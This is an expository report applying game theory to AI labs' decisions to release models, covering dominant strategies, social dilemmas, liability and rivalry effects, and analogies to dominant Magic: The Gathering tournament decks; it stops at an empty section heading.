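# Degenerate equilibria in competition between AI developers: when shipping at maximum capability is the dominant strategy

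## The decision to ship and the terms needed to analyse it

The companies that build the most capable AI systems compete for customers, staff and investors, and each decides for itself when to release a new model and in what form. A common worry is that, under this competition, each company may do best by releasing the most capable system it has, whatever the others do, even though all of them would be better off if everyone waited. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has precise terms for such situations. The resulting equilibrium is degenerate in the sense that one strategy has displaced the others, and no company can do better by abandoning it alone.

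### What a lab decides when a model is ready

In this report, a lab is a developer of frontier systems. A lab ships at maximum capability, or simply ships, when it releases its most capable system as soon as that system exists. It holds back when it limits a new model, delays it or keeps it for internal use. There are many options in between, and *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) describes a spectrum from staged access through hosted services to downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and fully open systems. A lab that sells full access through a hosted service is still shipping, even if it never publishes the weights.

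*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for this decision when the model can find security flaws in software. The lab chooses a window, the number of weeks during which only defenders may use the model. A window of zero is a public release, and at the other extreme the lab withholds the model from everybody. The lab's payoff is the defenders' welfare minus a fixed penalty for each week of delay. For the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview, two models from the AI company Anthropic, the formula gives a best window of 24 weeks. Anthropic did give selected partners early access to Mythos Preview.

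The 24 weeks follow from the modelling choices of Landolt and colleagues and do not measure what real labs want. They chose the weekly cost of delay from the range in which waiting for a limited time is worthwhile, counted the defenders' welfare in full as the lab's own gain, and left out rival labs. Competition would enter the model through the cost of delay, because a rival with a similar product raises that cost, and the best window shrinks as the cost rises.

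Shipping brings a lab revenue and users, which help it raise investment. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), moving first also brings access to the best talent and data, and the chance to set industry standards. An early lead can also reinforce itself. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) point out that a lab can use its users' prompts and corrections to improve the model and so attract more users. They also point to switching costs, since a customer whose AI agent has learned their habits loses something by moving to another supplier. Delay puts these gains at risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a lab that postpones a release for more testing and loses market share to less cautious competitors.

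Choi and colleagues also list the advantage that a lab with better models than its rivals makes faster progress on the next one, because the models help with the programming. The lab gets this advantage by using its models internally, so the advantage does not depend on shipping, except to the extent that sales pay for the computing.

However, shipping a dangerous or faulty model can lose the lab money and damage its reputation. But many harms fall on outsiders, so Choi and colleagues assume that the firm pays for only part of the damage through liability. Other labs may suffer too. In Fudenberg and Koh's model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a disaster permanently ends the profits of both competing firms, whichever was ahead.

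### Two labs and one table

Suppose two labs, A and B, each have a finished model and must decide once whether to ship it or hold it back, without knowing what the other will do. The labs are the *players*. A *strategy* is a player's complete plan of action, which here is just the choice to ship or hold back, because each player moves only once. A *payoff* is a number that measures how much a player values an outcome. It can reflect money, reputation and concern for the public, so a lab that cares about safety for its own sake may have different payoffs from one that does not.

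In this example, shipping adds 3 to the shipper's payoff, and each release subtracts 2 from both labs' payoffs because an accident or a public backlash would hurt the whole industry. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

| | B holds back | B ships |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| **A ships** | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

If both labs hold back, each gets 0. If only A ships, A gains 3 and each lab loses 2, so A gets 3 − 2 = 1 and B gets −2. The top right cell is the same case with the labs swapped. If both ship, each gains 3 and loses 2 for each release, so each gets 3 − 4 = −1.

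A *best response* is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. If B holds back, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by shipping, so A ships. If B ships, A gets −2 by holding back and −1 by shipping, so A ships again. Shipping is therefore *strictly dominant* for A, because it gives A more than holding back does whatever B chooses, and A doesn't need to guess what B will do. B faces the same payoffs, so shipping is strictly dominant for B too.

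A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own. The bottom right cell is one, since a lab that withdrew its model while the other kept shipping would fall from −1 to −2. It is the only one, because a lab that holds back in any other cell gains by shipping, moving from 0 to 1 in the top left cell and from −2 to −1 in the two mixed cells. The equilibrium is *Pareto-inferior*, meaning that another outcome is better for at least one player and worse for none. Here mutual restraint is better for both. A two-player game with this structure is called a prisoner's dilemma, after the story of two prisoners who each do better by confessing, although both do worse if they both confess than if they both stay silent.

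Pareto-inferiority in this table refers only to the labs' payoffs. The public is not a player, so its losses count only to the extent that they affect the labs. Its gains don't count either, so the table leaves out the benefits people would miss if both labs held back. An outcome that is better for every lab may therefore be better or worse for everyone else.

Sometimes a strategy is only *weakly dominant*, which means it never does worse than the alternative and does better in at least one case. Suppose a lab shipping alone earned 2 instead of 3, with everything else unchanged. Shipping and holding back would then both earn 2 against a rival that holds back, and shipping would still earn 1 more against a rival that ships. This creates a second equilibrium in which both labs hold back, since neither gains by shipping alone. That restraint can last, but it breaks down as soon as either lab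 has some doubt that the other will hold back.

Dominance alone does not make a dilemma. Go back to the original table and lower the cost of each release from 2 to 1. Shipping is still strictly dominant, but two labs that both ship now get 3 − 2 = 1 each, which is better than the 0 they get by waiting. Competition has then led them to the outcome they prefer. (With more labs, the costs of more releases add up, and even a cost of 1 can be enough for a dilemma.)

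The same pattern occurs in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which uses a race between two companies. In any single round, an unsafe company gets a payoff of 2.4 against a safe rival and 2.0 against an unsafe one, while a safe company gets 1.0 and 0.6. Unsafe development strictly dominates, and two unsafe companies get twice as much as two safe ones. The harm in that game comes from a risk that builds up over the rounds and that the single-round payoffs do not include. Anyone who claims that the labs face a dilemma therefore has to show both that shipping is best for each lab and that universal shipping is worse for the labs than universal restraint.

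### Speed, safety effort and capability at release

The table is about releases, but most formal models of AI competition are not. The literature often conflates three quantities. *Speed of development* is how fast a lab's best system improves, whether or not anyone outside has seen it. *Safety effort* is the money, time or computing a lab devotes to making its systems less dangerous. *Capability at release* is how powerful a system the lab lets outsiders use.

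*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and influential model of safety effort. Each team chooses a level of precaution s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus s, the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, and disaster follows with probability 1 − s. "Capability" here means a team's skill at building AI, which the team does not choose. The model does not include a decision by the winner about whether to ship its finished system.

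Other models combine speed and safety effort in one decision. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which a developer who follows safety procedures gives up some of its payoff and moves at speed 1, while one who ignores them keeps that payoff and moves faster. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a system with abilities as broad as a person's.) Combining the two is a reasonable simplification if safety work mostly slows a lab down, but it cannot represent a lab that develops quickly and releases cautiously.

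Two recent models study the choice of development speed on its own. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) has each lab choose the share of its computing that goes to capability research. Safety effort is fixed, and the services that labs sell to customers do not enter their payoffs, so the model deliberately leaves out most of the commercial reason for shipping. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let each firm choose any speed from a full pause to a full race, while safety improves at a steady rate that neither firm controls. They separate a firm's internal capability from what it has deployed only in an extension.

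A result about racing may not apply to shipping, for several reasons. The first is that the danger may come from a different source. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that the danger comes from developing the technology, not from using it. Firms that stop developing keep earning from what they have already built, at no further risk. Under that assumption, a lab has no safety reason to withhold a finished model, and shipping it is sensible. If the danger comes from use, for example by criminals who attack software with a model, then releasing the model creates the risk, and fast development in private may do little harm for a while.

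Restraint about one quantity can also leave another unchanged or even increase it. Gan points out that customer services, capability research and safety research all use the same chips. A lab that keeps a new model from the public needs less computing to serve customers and could use the spare capacity for research. It would be holding back in the table's sense while also racing, at least until the lost sales reduced what it could spend on chips. Conversely, a lab may develop slowly and still release everything it has on the day it is ready.

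Models of release itself are rarer. Landolt and colleagues present one, but it includes only one lab. The model by Choi and colleagues comes closest to the subject of this report, because its two competing firms choose when to deploy.

### The strong claim and the weak claim

The claim that competition forces labs to ship has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, shipping is best for a lab whatever its rivals do. In the weak form, shipping is best for a lab only because its rivals ship, and it would hold back if it could count on them to do the same.

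The two-lab table shows the strong form, but a different assumption about the danger produces the weak form. Suppose the first release lowers each lab's payoff by 2, a second release adds no further danger, and shipping raises the shipper's payoff by 1. A lab that ships alone then gets 1 − 2 = −1, which is worse than the 0 it gets from mutual restraint. If its rival has already shipped, however, holding back gives −2 and shipping gives −1. Both labs shipping is still an equilibrium and still worse for them than both holding back, but now mutual restraint is an equilibrium as well. Game theorists call this an assurance game.

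Fudenberg and Koh find both forms in one model in *Racing to Ruin*, although their firms decide whether to continue development, not whether to release. When the risk is low relative to the profit from further progress, a firm continues regardless of what its rival does. When the risk is high, it prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops. On this account, which claim is true depends on the risk relative to the profit, so the answer could change as the systems grow more capable.

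Choi and colleagues divide deployment cases in a similar way. Their firms can deploy at once, which secures a larger market share, or test first and deploy later. Premature deployment by both firms is sometimes the only equilibrium and sometimes one of several, and Choi and colleagues attribute the second case to "fear of missing out". The second case matches the weak claim well, and the first is close to the strong claim but not identical. A strictly dominant strategy for every player guarantees a single equilibrium, but a game can have a single equilibrium without any dominant strategy.

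They also find a case that fits neither claim. If the firms' technologies are similar and testing reveals little, a firm may prefer to let its rival deploy first and learn from the result. Shipping is then not the best response, even when the rival ships.

It is hard to tell from executives' statements which form applies to them. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so", and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed that he would prefer it. Fudenberg and Koh quote the exchange and take it to suggest that each firm would slow down only if its rivals did the same, which is the weak form. But a lab in a prisoner's dilemma could truthfully give the same answers, because it too prefers mutual restraint to a race. The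 two forms differ in what a lab would do if it knew that all its rivals had stopped and that it would face no penalty for continuing. Amodei added that it is "very hard to have an enforceable agreement", and the need for enforcement fits the strong form somewhat better, because in an assurance game each side has its own reason to keep an agreement as long as it can see the other side keeping it.

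## How private gain and shared harm make shipping dominant

The dilemma between labs A and B is the two-lab case of a general pattern in which a lab that ships keeps the gain while every lab bears some of the harm. With more labs, the harm from one release can look small to each of them even when their combined loss exceeds the gain.

### From two labs to many

Suppose n labs each decide once whether to ship. Shipping gives the shipper a gain of b, and each shipped system reduces every lab's payoff by h, including the shipper's. If m of the other labs ship, a lab that holds back gets −mh. If it ships too, it gets b − (m + 1)h. Shipping therefore changes its payoff by b − h regardless of m, so shipping is strictly dominant whenever b is greater than h.

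If every lab holds back, each gets 0, and if every lab ships, each gets b − nh, so all of them are worse off shipping when b < nh. Shipping is dominant yet leaves every lab worse off when h < b < nh, meaning that the gain from a release is larger than the harm it does to the shipper but smaller than the harm it does to all the labs together. Such a game is a *social dilemma*, in which every player has a dominant strategy and all do worse when all follow it.

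The next example has five labs, with a gain of 3 and a harm of 1 per release. The table shows one lab's payoff for each number of other labs that ship.

| Other labs that ship | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Payoff from holding back** | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 |
| **Payoff from shipping** | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

Each release adds 2 to the shipper's payoff and takes 1 from each of the four other labs, so it lowers the labs' combined payoff by 2. Each lab does better by shipping whatever the others do, so all five ship and each ends at −2 instead of the 0 it would get if none shipped. If one lab withdrew its model while the others kept shipping, its payoff would fall from −2 to −4 and each rival would gain 1.

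The dilemma arises only with four or more labs. With the same gain and harm, two labs are better off if both ship than if neither does, and three labs break even.

### Where the idea comes from

The best-known version of this argument is Hardin's (1968) *Tragedy of the Commons*, which describes a pasture open to all, a scenario taken from an 1833 pamphlet by William Forster Lloyd. A herdsman who adds an animal receives nearly all of its value, which Hardin set at +1. The harm from the extra overgrazing is −1, but all the herdsmen share it, so the owner bears only a fraction. Each herdsman therefore keeps adding animals, and together they ruin the pasture.

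With Hardin's numbers, adding an animal is dominant, but it doesn't leave everyone worse off. If the animal is worth 1 and the total damage is also 1, the herdsmen as a group lose nothing. Dawes (1980) pointed this out in a footnote to *Social Dilemmas* and gave an example in which the group does lose. Ten bulls on a pasture weigh 1,000 pounds each, and adding an eleventh reduces the weight of every animal to 900. A herdsman with one bull who adds the eleventh goes from 1,000 pounds of cattle to 1,800, while the total on the pasture falls from 10,000 to 9,900. In the notation used for the labs, b is 900, h is 100 and nh is 1,000, so both conditions hold.

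Hardin also discussed pollution, which is closer to the case of shipping because the damage comes from putting something into the commons. A factory owner dumps waste because treating it would cost him more than his share of the damage. Dawes (1973), in *The Commons Dilemma Game*, gave the example of drivers deciding whether to buy an anti-pollution device for their cars. A driver who doesn't buy one saves the full price, while everyone shares the dirty air equally. Part of a lab's gain from shipping may likewise be the money it saved on testing and safeguards.

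*Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling 1973) begins with hockey players who went without helmets. One of them had told *Newsweek* that this was foolish, but that he did it "because the other guys don't". His reason fits the weak claim better than the strong one, but the article covers both kinds of case. The economist Thomas Schelling drew a curve for the payoff from each choice, plotted against the number of other players who choose restraint. In the many-player prisoner's dilemma, both curves rise to the right because everyone gains when others show restraint. The curve for the dominant choice is higher throughout, but the right end of the lower curve is above the left end of the upper one, so everyone does better when all show restraint than when none do.

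For the five labs, both curves are straight lines. The payoff from shipping rises from −2, when all four others ship, to 2, when none of them does. Over the same range, the payoff from holding back rises from −4 to 0. The shipping line is always 2 higher, yet each lab gets 0 if all hold back and −2 if all ship. The diagram also shows that at least four labs must hold back together to do better than they would if all five shipped.

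Dawes expressed the same two properties as inequalities. Let D(m) be the payoff to each defector, and C(m) the payoff to each cooperator, when m players cooperate. A social dilemma with N players requires D(m) > C(m + 1) for every m from 0 to N − 1, and D(0) < C(N). If defecting means shipping, these inequalities become b > h and b < nh under the labs' payoffs.

Dawes described an experimental game with almost the same structure as the five-lab example. Each of three players holds up a red or a blue poker chip. A red chip pays its holder $3 but costs each of the three players a $1 fine, and a blue chip pays $1 with no fine. Choosing red instead of blue brings a player $2 more in payment and $1 more in fines, so red is better by $1 whatever the others choose. Yet if all three choose red, each ends up with nothing, when each would have earned $1 if all had chosen blue.

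Van Lange (2013) credits Dawes as one of the first to formally coin the term "social dilemma" and notes that researchers have since defined it in various ways. Some of these definitions include games without a dominant strategy, so calling competition between AI developers a social dilemma does not establish that shipping at maximum capability is the dominant strategy.

### Why the best response is the maximum

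In the game so far, a lab can only ship or hold back, so the game doesn't explain why a lab would release its most capable system rather than a somewhat weaker one. Suppose each lab chooses the capability x of what it releases, from 0 for nothing to 1 for its best system. It gains 3x, and every lab suffers harm equal to the sum of all five labs' x values.

Raising x by 0.1 brings a lab 0.3 in extra gain and 0.1 in extra harm, for a net gain of 0.2. This is true at every level of capability and whatever its rivals release, so full capability is the dominant strategy. When all five labs choose it, each gets −2, as before.

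The result depends on gain and harm both rising linearly with capability. The last step up in capability is then worth as much to the lab as the first, so a lab that gains from releasing anything gains most from releasing everything. Hardin's conclusion that each herdsman adds cattle "without limit" needs the same condition. In Dawes's example, suppose that each further bull takes another 100 pounds off every animal and that the other nine herdsmen keep one bull each. With five bulls, the tenth herdsman has 3,000 pounds of cattle. A sixth bull adds nothing and a seventh lowers his total to 2,800, so he overgrazes the pasture but has no reason to go beyond five bulls.

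A lab may also stop short of maximum capability if its private costs rise fast enough. Suppose it must compensate outsiders for damage, at a cost of 2x². This cost is small for weak systems and climbs steeply for strong ones, which is plausible if the most capable systems can do disproportionate damage. The part of the payoff that the lab controls is now 3x − x − 2x², or 2x − 2x². Its slope is 2 − 4x, so more capability raises the payoff up to x = 0.5 and lowers it beyond that. The lab's best choice still doesn't depend on what its rivals do, so 0.5 is a dominant strategy, but it is only half of what the lab could release.

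A level of 0.5 is still too high for the group. With all five labs at 0.5, each gets 1.5 − 2.5 − 0.5 = −1.5. If all five chose the same level x, each would get 3x − 5x − 2x², which is highest at x = 0. Liability to outsiders has made the labs more cautious, but they still ignore the harm they do to one another.

A weaker liability rule might not change the releases at all. If the liability is cx², the slope of a lab's payoff at full capability is 2 − 2c, so the labs pay more but still release at the maximum as long as c is 1 or less. If the liability is linear, cx, the labs release at full capability when c is below 2 and release nothing when it is above 2.

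How the gain grows with capability matters in the same way. If most customers don't need the last increment of capability, the gain levels off and a lab may stop short of its maximum even without liability. If customers move to whichever model is best, the last increment may be worth more than all the earlier ones combined. Showing that labs do best to ship at maximum capability therefore takes more than showing that they do best to ship something, because the last increment must still bring a lab more than it costs the lab.

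### How much depends on the premises

**A lab bears only a share of the harm.** If a lab had to pay for all the harm its release did to the five labs, it would gain 3 and lose 5 by releasing, so it would hold back. How much of that harm it pays for depends partly on the law. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models firms that deploy AI agents and choose how much effort to spend checking the agents' work. Checking also helps other firms, for example through shared tools and safety knowledge. A firm that bears only a fraction of the social cost of failures checks less than a planner would want, but its checking falls to zero only as that fraction approaches zero. Partial responsibility likewise produces partial caution in the labs that stop at 0.5.

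A catastrophe could hit every lab with full force, including the one that caused it, whereas the harm from overgrazing is divided among everyone who shares the pasture. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two players racing to deploy AGI. The first to deploy receives the system's economic value, minus the follower's market share, if the system is aligned, meaning that it does what its developers intend. If it isn't, the first player bears a disaster cost. With a 90% chance of alignment, and ignoring the follower's share and the cost of investment, deploying is better than leaving the system unused only if the disaster cost is less than nine times the value. Above that level, a player who could count on its rival to wait would also wait, so deployment is no longer dominant.

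This argument for restraint is weaker if the harm comes late. Dawes noted that most social dilemmas are also "social traps", in which an immediate reward leads to a later punishment, and that people may discount the punishment because it is far off. A delayed harm may also be too small to outweigh the gains along the way. In the race in *Humans Are More Diverse*, each company builds up its own risk of losing everything it has earned, so the harm is not shared. In a nine-round race against an unsafe rival, a company that is always unsafe collects 18 from the rounds and one that is always safe collects 5.4. Ignoring the prize for winning, the unsafe plan has the higher expected payoff if the chance of losing everything is below 70%.

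**The gain does not shrink as others ship.** In practice rivals compete for the same customers, so a release may bring in less when others have already shipped. Shipping can still be dominant if the drop is small. If each rival's release cut a lab's gain by 0.4, the last of the five labs to ship would still gain 1.4, more than the harm of 1. If each cut it by 0.6, the last lab would gain only 0.6, so it would hold back. In the AGI race of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the drop is extreme because the follower's expected market share is close to zero. The gain can also grow as others ship, in which case shipping may be the best response only to rivals who ship.

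**The harm adds up evenly.** This assumption makes harm a straight line, and Schelling warned that straight lines are "somewhat prejudicial in their simplicity". Suppose instead that the first release does most of the damage, as in the two-lab example of the weak claim. It reduces every lab's payoff by 4, and each of the next four releases reduces it by only 0.25. The total reduction is still 5, so every lab still ends up at −2 if all five ship. But a lab that ships alone now gets 3 − 4 = −1, while a lab that follows another gains 3 − 0.25 = 2.75 by shipping. With the same total harm, the example now supports the weak claim instead of the strong one.

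In the other example, the first two releases do no harm and each later one lowers every lab's payoff by 2. Shipping is still dominant, and if every lab ships, each ends up with −3. But the labs' combined payoff is now highest when exactly two of them ship, rather than when none do, and someone has to decide which two. Schelling found the same difficulty in vaccination. If the best coverage is 90% of the population, there has to be some way to choose who goes without.

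**The model assumes that all labs are alike.** Suppose instead that one of the five gains 6 from shipping and the others still gain 3. Shipping is still dominant for all of them, but the large lab now gets 6 − 5 = 1 when everyone ships, which is better than the 0 it gets when everyone holds back. Schelling described a similar case in which the 10% of players who gain most from the dominant choice would never join the others in restraint. Compared with universal shipping, all five labs would do better if only the large one shipped, since it would get 5 instead of 1 and the others would each get −1 instead of −2. But the four smaller labs would have to accept a loss while their strongest competitor gained.

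**A lab counts only what happens to itself.** Dawes distinguished external payoffs, such as money, from the utilities that guide behaviour. People donate to public television although their gift makes no difference to the service, and many would not rob a bank even if they were sure to get away with it. A situation can therefore be a dilemma when payoffs are measured in money but not when they are measured in the utilities of the people involved.

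In the five-lab example, if a lab gives each rival's payoff a weight of w compared with its own, shipping adds 2 and subtracts 4w, so the lab holds back once w exceeds 0.5. Few companies care half as much about a competitor as about themselves. Concern for the public could have more effect, because the public's losses may be many times larger than the labs', so even a small weight on them could outweigh a gain of 2. But that concern could also encourage a lab to ship if it expects its model to do a great deal of good. Dawes observed that altruism can only work when people know how their choices affect others. Those effects may be the hardest thing to know about a new kind of system.

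Hardin had little faith in conscience. He argued that people who heed appeals to have fewer children leave fewer descendants, so such people gradually disappear from the population. Dawes thought Hardin dismissed conscience too quickly, since people have died for it. Some evidence also suggests that social pressure can work in small groups. According to Econlib's encyclopedia article *The Tragedy of the Commons*, shame keeps members of Hutterite religious colonies contributing their share until a colony approaches 150 people. There are far fewer frontier labs than that, but the Hutterites live together and share a faith, while labs answer to investors, so the comparison offers only limited hope.

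### When a lab wants to be ahead

Concern for others can also be negative. Dawes cites experiments in which some people seemed to want the largest possible gap between their own payoff and everyone else's. Catalini and colleagues use a similar motive in a model of an AI arms race between two economies. Each economy's payoff is its own capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ > 0 measures the strength of the rivalry. They assume that alignment work slows capability growth. An economy that pauses to improve alignment then loses security relative to a rival that keeps racing, so both push alignment towards the lowest level they can tolerate. Catalini and colleagues apply the same reasoning to competing labs, as part of an argument for open models. They present it as a sketch and leave the full formal treatment for a later version.

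They attribute the incentive to race to ψ being positive, but the formula does not support this. An extra unit of capability adds one unit to an economy's own payoff whatever ψ is, so racing would be dominant even for an economy that didn't care about its rival. The parameter ψ determines how much that unit harms the other side. If both economies reach the same capability m, each gets (1 − ψ)m, and if neither builds anything, each gets 0, so racing leaves them worse off only when ψ is greater than 1. When ψ is less than 1, both are better off by their own measure after racing, and the case for a dilemma has to rest on the damage from misaligned systems, which the payoff formula leaves out.

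The shared-harm model has the same algebra as the rivalry formula. In the continuous five-lab example, a lab with capability x has a payoff of 3x minus the sum of all five labs' capabilities, which equals 2x minus the sum of its four rivals' capabilities. Dividing by 2 changes none of the labs' choices and gives x minus half of each rival's capability, which is the rivalry formula with ψ = 0.5. The four weights add up to 2, which is above the threshold of 1, so universal shipping is again worse than universal restraint.

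The payoffs look the same in both accounts, but the accounts differ in what would end the dilemma. If rivals' releases hurt a lab through accidents and public backlash, safer models reduce the harm. In the five-lab example, once the harm per release falls below 0.6, the labs would all rather ship together than hold back together. But if a lab is hurt because its rivals get ahead, a rival's perfectly safe model does just as much damage as an unsafe one. Rivalry can also leave labs with nothing to gain from an agreement. When the weights on the rivals add up to exactly 1, each lab gets 0 whether all of them race or all of them stop.

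The rivalry account also explains development better than shipping. A government can use a powerful model for security without releasing it, so an arms race gives it a reason to build the model but not to sell it. For a company, the pressure to ship depends on who is judging the competition. Customers can compare only the models they can use, while investors may also judge a lab by a model it has shown them in private.

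## What a degenerate metagame is and how competitors settle into one

The payoffs explain why a single lab would ship, but labs enter the industry at different times, watch their competitors and adjust. Players of competitive card and video games call the pattern of strategies in use among them the *metagame*. They call a strategy *degenerate* when it makes the other options pointless. Both words also have technical meanings that are easy to confuse with these.

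### The senses of "degenerate"

In the mathematics of two-player games, degeneracy is a matter of ties. A *pure strategy* is one definite choice, such as shipping, and a *mixed strategy* picks among pure strategies at random with fixed probabilities. A game is degenerate if some mixed strategy has more pure best responses than the number of pure strategies it mixes. (A pure strategy counts as a mixture of one.)

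An ordinary prisoner's dilemma is not degenerate in this sense. If B ships with probability p in the two-lab table, A gets −2p on average by holding back and 1 − 2p by shipping, so shipping is better by 1 whatever p is. Shipping is therefore A's only best response to any strategy B uses, pure or mixed, so there are never more best responses than pure strategies in B's mix. The variant in which shipping is only weakly dominant is degenerate, because shipping and holding back tie against a rival that holds back, so one pure strategy has two best responses.

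Game designers use "degenerate" differently. Skeleton Code Machine's *What is a degenerate game state?* quotes the textbook *Rules of Play*, which defines a degenerate strategy as one that "ensures victory every time". The textbook's example comes from the card game Magic: The Gathering, in which some early card combinations could beat an opponent on the first turn. Shipping doesn't fit this definition, because no lab wins when all of them ship. The game-design writer Julian Pritchard used the prisoner's dilemma as an example of a dominant strategy that is not degenerate.

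Skeleton Code Machine uses a broader definition, in which play still follows the rules but collapses into a simpler and different kind of game. In a three-player war game, for instance, each player may wait for the other two to weaken each other, so nobody attacks. Waiting doesn't guarantee victory, but the game no longer involves fighting. Competition between labs could collapse in a similar way if it shifted from price, reliability and safety to releasing the strongest model first. Applying the term to labs extends the designers' use of it and adds the condition that the players end up worse off, which the broader definition deliberately leaves out.

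### What players mean by the metagame

Richard Garfield, who created Magic, helped to popularise the word "metagame" among game designers. Each Magic player builds a deck before the match, so much of the contest takes place before anyone plays a card. Garfield used the term very broadly, so that it covers a deck, a reputation and an insult across the table. Debus's *Metagames* lists Garfield's four categories: what a player brings to a game, what a player takes away from it, what happens between games, and what happens during a game other than the game itself.

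Debus separates five notions that writers had run together under this one word. The notion closest to competition between labs is the "rule metagame", the body of advice about how to play that a community works out for itself. The advice can carry some force, since players who ignore it may face complaints or lose their chance of a place in a leading team. (Nigel Howard's formal metagames, in which players choose policies for responding to one another's policies, are a different idea.)

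Jaffe (2013) modeled part of this mathematically in *Understanding Game Balance with Quantitative Methods*. In his model, players join a fighting game one at a time. Each newcomer picks the character most likely to beat a random existing player and never switches. Jaffe showed that as the community grows, its mix of characters approaches a Nash equilibrium. He then used fans' estimates of how the 39 characters of *Street Fighter 4* fare against one another to calculate an equilibrium. It contained nine characters, and the most common, Balrog, made up about a third of the mix.

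Real communities never match an equilibrium exactly, so Jaffe also considered "near-stable" metagames, in which a newcomer can win at most 55% of matches and so has little reason to choose differently from the rest. By that standard, even a community in which 75% of players choose Balrog could persist.

His proof covers only *zero-sum* games, in which one player's gain is always another's loss. But no proof is needed when a strategy is strictly dominant, as shipping is in the labs' game, because every newcomer will ship whatever the other labs do. If eight newcomers join two labs that hold back, 80% of the field ships, even if the original two never switch.

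In many games, popular strategies have counters, so players don't converge on one. Law of Game Design's *Theory* calls this a rotating metagame. When one deck becomes common, players switch to a deck that beats it, and when that deck becomes common, they switch again. In the labs' game, shipping at maximum capability has no counter, because no other strategy earns a lab more when its competitors are all shipping. Selling caution as a product would be a counter if enough customers paid extra for it, but the payoffs would then differ from those assumed here.

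### A deck that dominated Magic tournaments

In the second half of 2025, a deck called Izzet Cauldron dominated tournaments in Standard, a Magic format that allows only fairly recent cards. It combined the cards Vivi Ornitier and Agatha's Soul Cauldron. Karsten (2025), in *Metagame Mentor*, analysed more than 1,000 decks from one weekend of events in Orlando. Karsten's later *Metagame Mentor* column (2025) covered a tournament in Baltimore, and Magic.gg's *Metagame Mentor* gave the figures for Liverpool. The win rates exclude matches between two Cauldron decks.

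| Event | Share of all decks | Win rate against other decks | Places in the top 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Orlando, August** | 29.9% | 63.1% | 6 |
| **Baltimore, October** | 31.9% | 61.3% | 5 |
| **Liverpool, November** | 29.2% | 60.6% | at least 5 |

For a while the metagame seemed about to shift. In Orlando, a fast red deck won 59% of its matches against Cauldron, though it made up only 4.4% of the field. By Baltimore, decks of this kind made up 18.5% of the field. But Cauldron players had put a low-mana defensive card back into their decks, and Karsten reported that this turned the matchup in their favour again.

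The publisher, Wizards of the Coast, banned Vivi Ornitier on November 10. *Banned and Restricted, November 10, 2025* (Klomparens, Klomparens and colleagues, 2025) said the deck had "no clear angle of counterplay". That was a slight exaggeration, since three rarer decks had winning records against it in Baltimore and one of them won the tournament. However, only three people had brought the winning deck, and one of the other two decks had a record of just 24 wins to 22.

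Cauldron never made up a majority of the entrants at these three events. An earlier deck came closer to displacing the rest. Wizards banned the card Oko, Thief of Crowns in 2019, after a championship where more than 60% of the field played one family of decks built around it, according to Hipsters of the Coast's *Banned in Standard* (2019). Those decks won about 53% of their matches against other decks even while other players were concentrating on beating them, according to Wizards of the Coast's *November 18, 2019, Banned and Restricted Announcement* (2019). Only one of the ten other most-played decks had slightly better than even odds against them, and the rest had no advantage. That looks much like a near-stable metagame. The Cauldron deck, by contrast, had about 30% of the field and a win rate above 60%, so it could still have spread much further.

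### Three conditions and three test cases

In this report, a metagame is degenerate if it meets three conditions. *Uniformity* means that one strategy has displaced the rest. *Stability* means that no player gains by being the only one to abandon that strategy. *Pareto-inferiority* means that the players could together bring about an alternative that leaves every one of them better off. The five-lab example meets all three conditions.

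Developers can all get stuck shipping at maximum capability even when doing so is not a dominant strategy, for example in an assurance game. Finding a degenerate metagame in the AI industry would therefore not settle whether the strong claim or the weak claim is true.

The definition rightly excludes conventions such as driving on one side of the road. Everyone drives on the same side, and nobody gains by switching alone, but drivers lose nothing by this because they would be no better off if everyone used the other side.

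The outcome can also be bad when labs don't all make the same choice. In the earlier example where competition for customers cuts a lab's gain from shipping by 0.6 for each rival that ships, four labs ship and one holds back. Each of the four gains 3 − 1.8 = 1.2 and loses 4, for a payoff of −2.8, and would get −3 if it stopped shipping. The fifth lab gets −4 and would get −4.4 if it shipped too. All five are worse off than if nobody shipped, and worse off than in the original example, where all five ship and get −2. "Degenerate" therefore describes the form of a bad outcome and does not measure how bad it is.

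The card game itself does not meet the definition if outcomes are measured in winnings. Kotaku's *A Cheap New Combo Is Ruining Magic* (2017) describes an earlier Standard season in which professionals complained that the best deck was boring and depended too much on luck. If every entrant had played it, each match would still have had a winner and a loser, and the tournament would have paid out the same prize money. One of the professionals, Ben Stark, pointed out that better players win less when luck matters more. Weaker players, however, gain what the better players lose. No other mix of decks could raise everyone's winnings, because the total is fixed. The metagame would be uniform and might be stable, but it could not be Pareto-inferior.

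If the players' payoffs include enjoyment, the game is no longer zero-sum, and a more varied field could be better for all of them. Dawes's distinction between money and the utilities that guide behaviour matters for labs too. If labs cared only about their shares of a market of fixed size, they would be no worse off as a group if they all shipped at maximum capability. To claim that all the labs are worse off, one has to name something they can all lose, such as public trust or their own safety.

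### How selection and imitation produce uniformity

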